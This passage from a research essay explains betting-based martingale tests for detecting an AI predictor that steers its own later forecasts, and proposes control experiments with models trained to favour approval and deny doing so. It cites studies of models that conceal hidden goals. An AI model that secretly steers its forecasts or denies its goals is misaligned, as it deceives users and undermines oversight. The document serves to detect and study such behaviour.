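Updates that share a cause provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose the drugs come in groups of ten, and updates within a group have a correlation of 0.1 because they depend on the same regulator. The tester would then need 1.9 times as many updates, or about 250.

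If the predictor openly states the forecasts it will make, comparing them with its current forecast requires testing far fewer drugs. About 25 would be enough if every answer had a random error of 0.05. The test would need about 46 if the gaps between the stated and current forecasts also varied between questions by 0.26 in log odds, as Gemini's did. Repeating the same question does not reduce this variation, so the tester needs more distinct questions.

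### Betting as the updates arrive

Repeating the significance test after every update would increase the chance of a false alarm. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) describes a method that avoids this by betting against the forecasts, as Vovk's imaginary bettor does.

Starting with 1 unit, the bettor decides before each update how many tickets to buy per unit of capital, λ. Each ticket costs the current forecast p, and the bettor sells it at the next forecast p′. The update therefore changes the capital from K to

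$$K' = K\left[1 + \lambda(p' - p)\right].$$

The bettor chooses a positive λ to bet that the forecast will rise and a negative λ to bet that it will fall. If the expected change in the forecast is zero, the quantity in brackets has an expected value of 1 for any λ, so the capital is a martingale too. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 shows that the capital then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Growth to 20 is therefore evidence against the forecasts at the 5 per cent level, whenever the tester decides to stop.

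Suppose the bettor always buys two tickets per unit of capital against the one-sided predictor. A good trial multiplies the capital by 1.6 and a bad one by 0.9. After 100 drugs, 25 of them with good trials, the bettor would have about 47 units. It would need about 80 drugs on average to reach 20 units, and about 120 for an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Against the honest predictor, the bettor would multiply its capital by 1.6 a quarter of the time and by 0.8 otherwise, an average factor of exactly 1.

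The same bets work on a single belief stream. Each day, the tester adds the latest news to the context, sells yesterday's tickets at the price set by the new forecast, and decides what to buy next. When several updates arrive together, the tester can divide the capital among them. Correlated updates will then slow the test without causing false alarms.

Noise in the forecasts can cause false alarms if it affects how many tickets the bettor buys. A bettor that spent all its capital at each update would buy more tickets when the forecast was too low by accident, and would gain when the error disappeared. If forecasts varied around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.05, its expected capital would grow to about 5 after 100 updates, even against a rational predictor. Fixing λ in advance prevents this if the errors average zero.

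A tester who does not know which way the forecasts will drift can put half the capital on rises and half on falls. The winning half then has to grow twice as much, which takes about 18 more drugs in this example. A bettor can also learn from earlier updates, but *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which applies betting to monitoring calibration, finds that a bettor with a long record of one pattern takes longer to adapt to a new one.

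Shafer lets testers decide to collect more data after seeing the first results, but they may report only the final result. A tester whose stake grows from 1 unit to 20 and then falls to 5 can claim only 5. A tester with several theories about the predictor's goal must also combine the results from all of them. If ten bettors start with 1 unit each, and one finishes with 60 while the others lose everything, the combined result is 6, because 10 units became 60.

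Winning the bets does not show why the forecasts drifted. An honest predictor that expected a quarter of trials to succeed when half did would lose faster than the one-sided predictor, and the bettor would reach 20 after about 25 drugs. The tester can distinguish the two by also betting on the trial results at the predictor's own odds. Those bets would succeed against the mistaken predictor but not against the one-sided one, which forecasts the trials correctly.

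### Testing the test

These calculations assume that the tester knows how the predictor distorts its forecasts, but a hidden goal might affect only a few topics, or only forecasts that people were about to act on. To learn how often the test would catch a real case, the tester needs control models with a known steering goal, and similar models without one to measure false alarms.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used controls to evaluate a betting test for a different problem. They fine-tuned three language models to undo their safety training, producing ten altered versions of each. The test used the toxicity of the models' writing to distinguish each altered version from the original. For Llama 3 8B, it detected even the least altered versions almost 80 per cent of the time with up to 2,000 samples. When they compared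 the original models with themselves, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent.

Models with known hidden goals also exist. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests a method for detecting deception on eight of them, seven of which come from the UK AI Security Institute. One steers users away from requests that would increase animal suffering, and another praises itself when users compare AI assistants. Both conceal or deny what they are doing. But goals like these do not involve forecasts, and no one seems to have published a martingale test of a model trained to steer its own later credences.

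Such an experiment could start from a language model fine-tuned on the Scientist AI objective. Bengio and colleagues suggest this kind of fine-tuning as a way to gather early evidence about the approach. The researchers would reward some copies for favouring approval and for denying that they do so, give others the same amount of training without that reward, and not tell the testers which were which. Twenty rewarded copies would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the testers caught 16 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 56 to 94 per cent.

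Some copies should have a floor, and others should update one-sidedly or exaggerate before a decision. Copies that build their distortion into the current forecast are also worth including. These should pass, so if the test flagged them, it would probably be detecting a side effect of the training.

Bengio and colleagues worry about goals that arise by accident, which may be harder to detect than goals that researchers deliberately reward. They suggest training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training losses. Finding many would refute their claim that such Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. The betting test could help with this search. If a lean changed direction between random starts, it would probably be an accident of the particular run, whereas a lean that recurred would point to the data or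 the training method.
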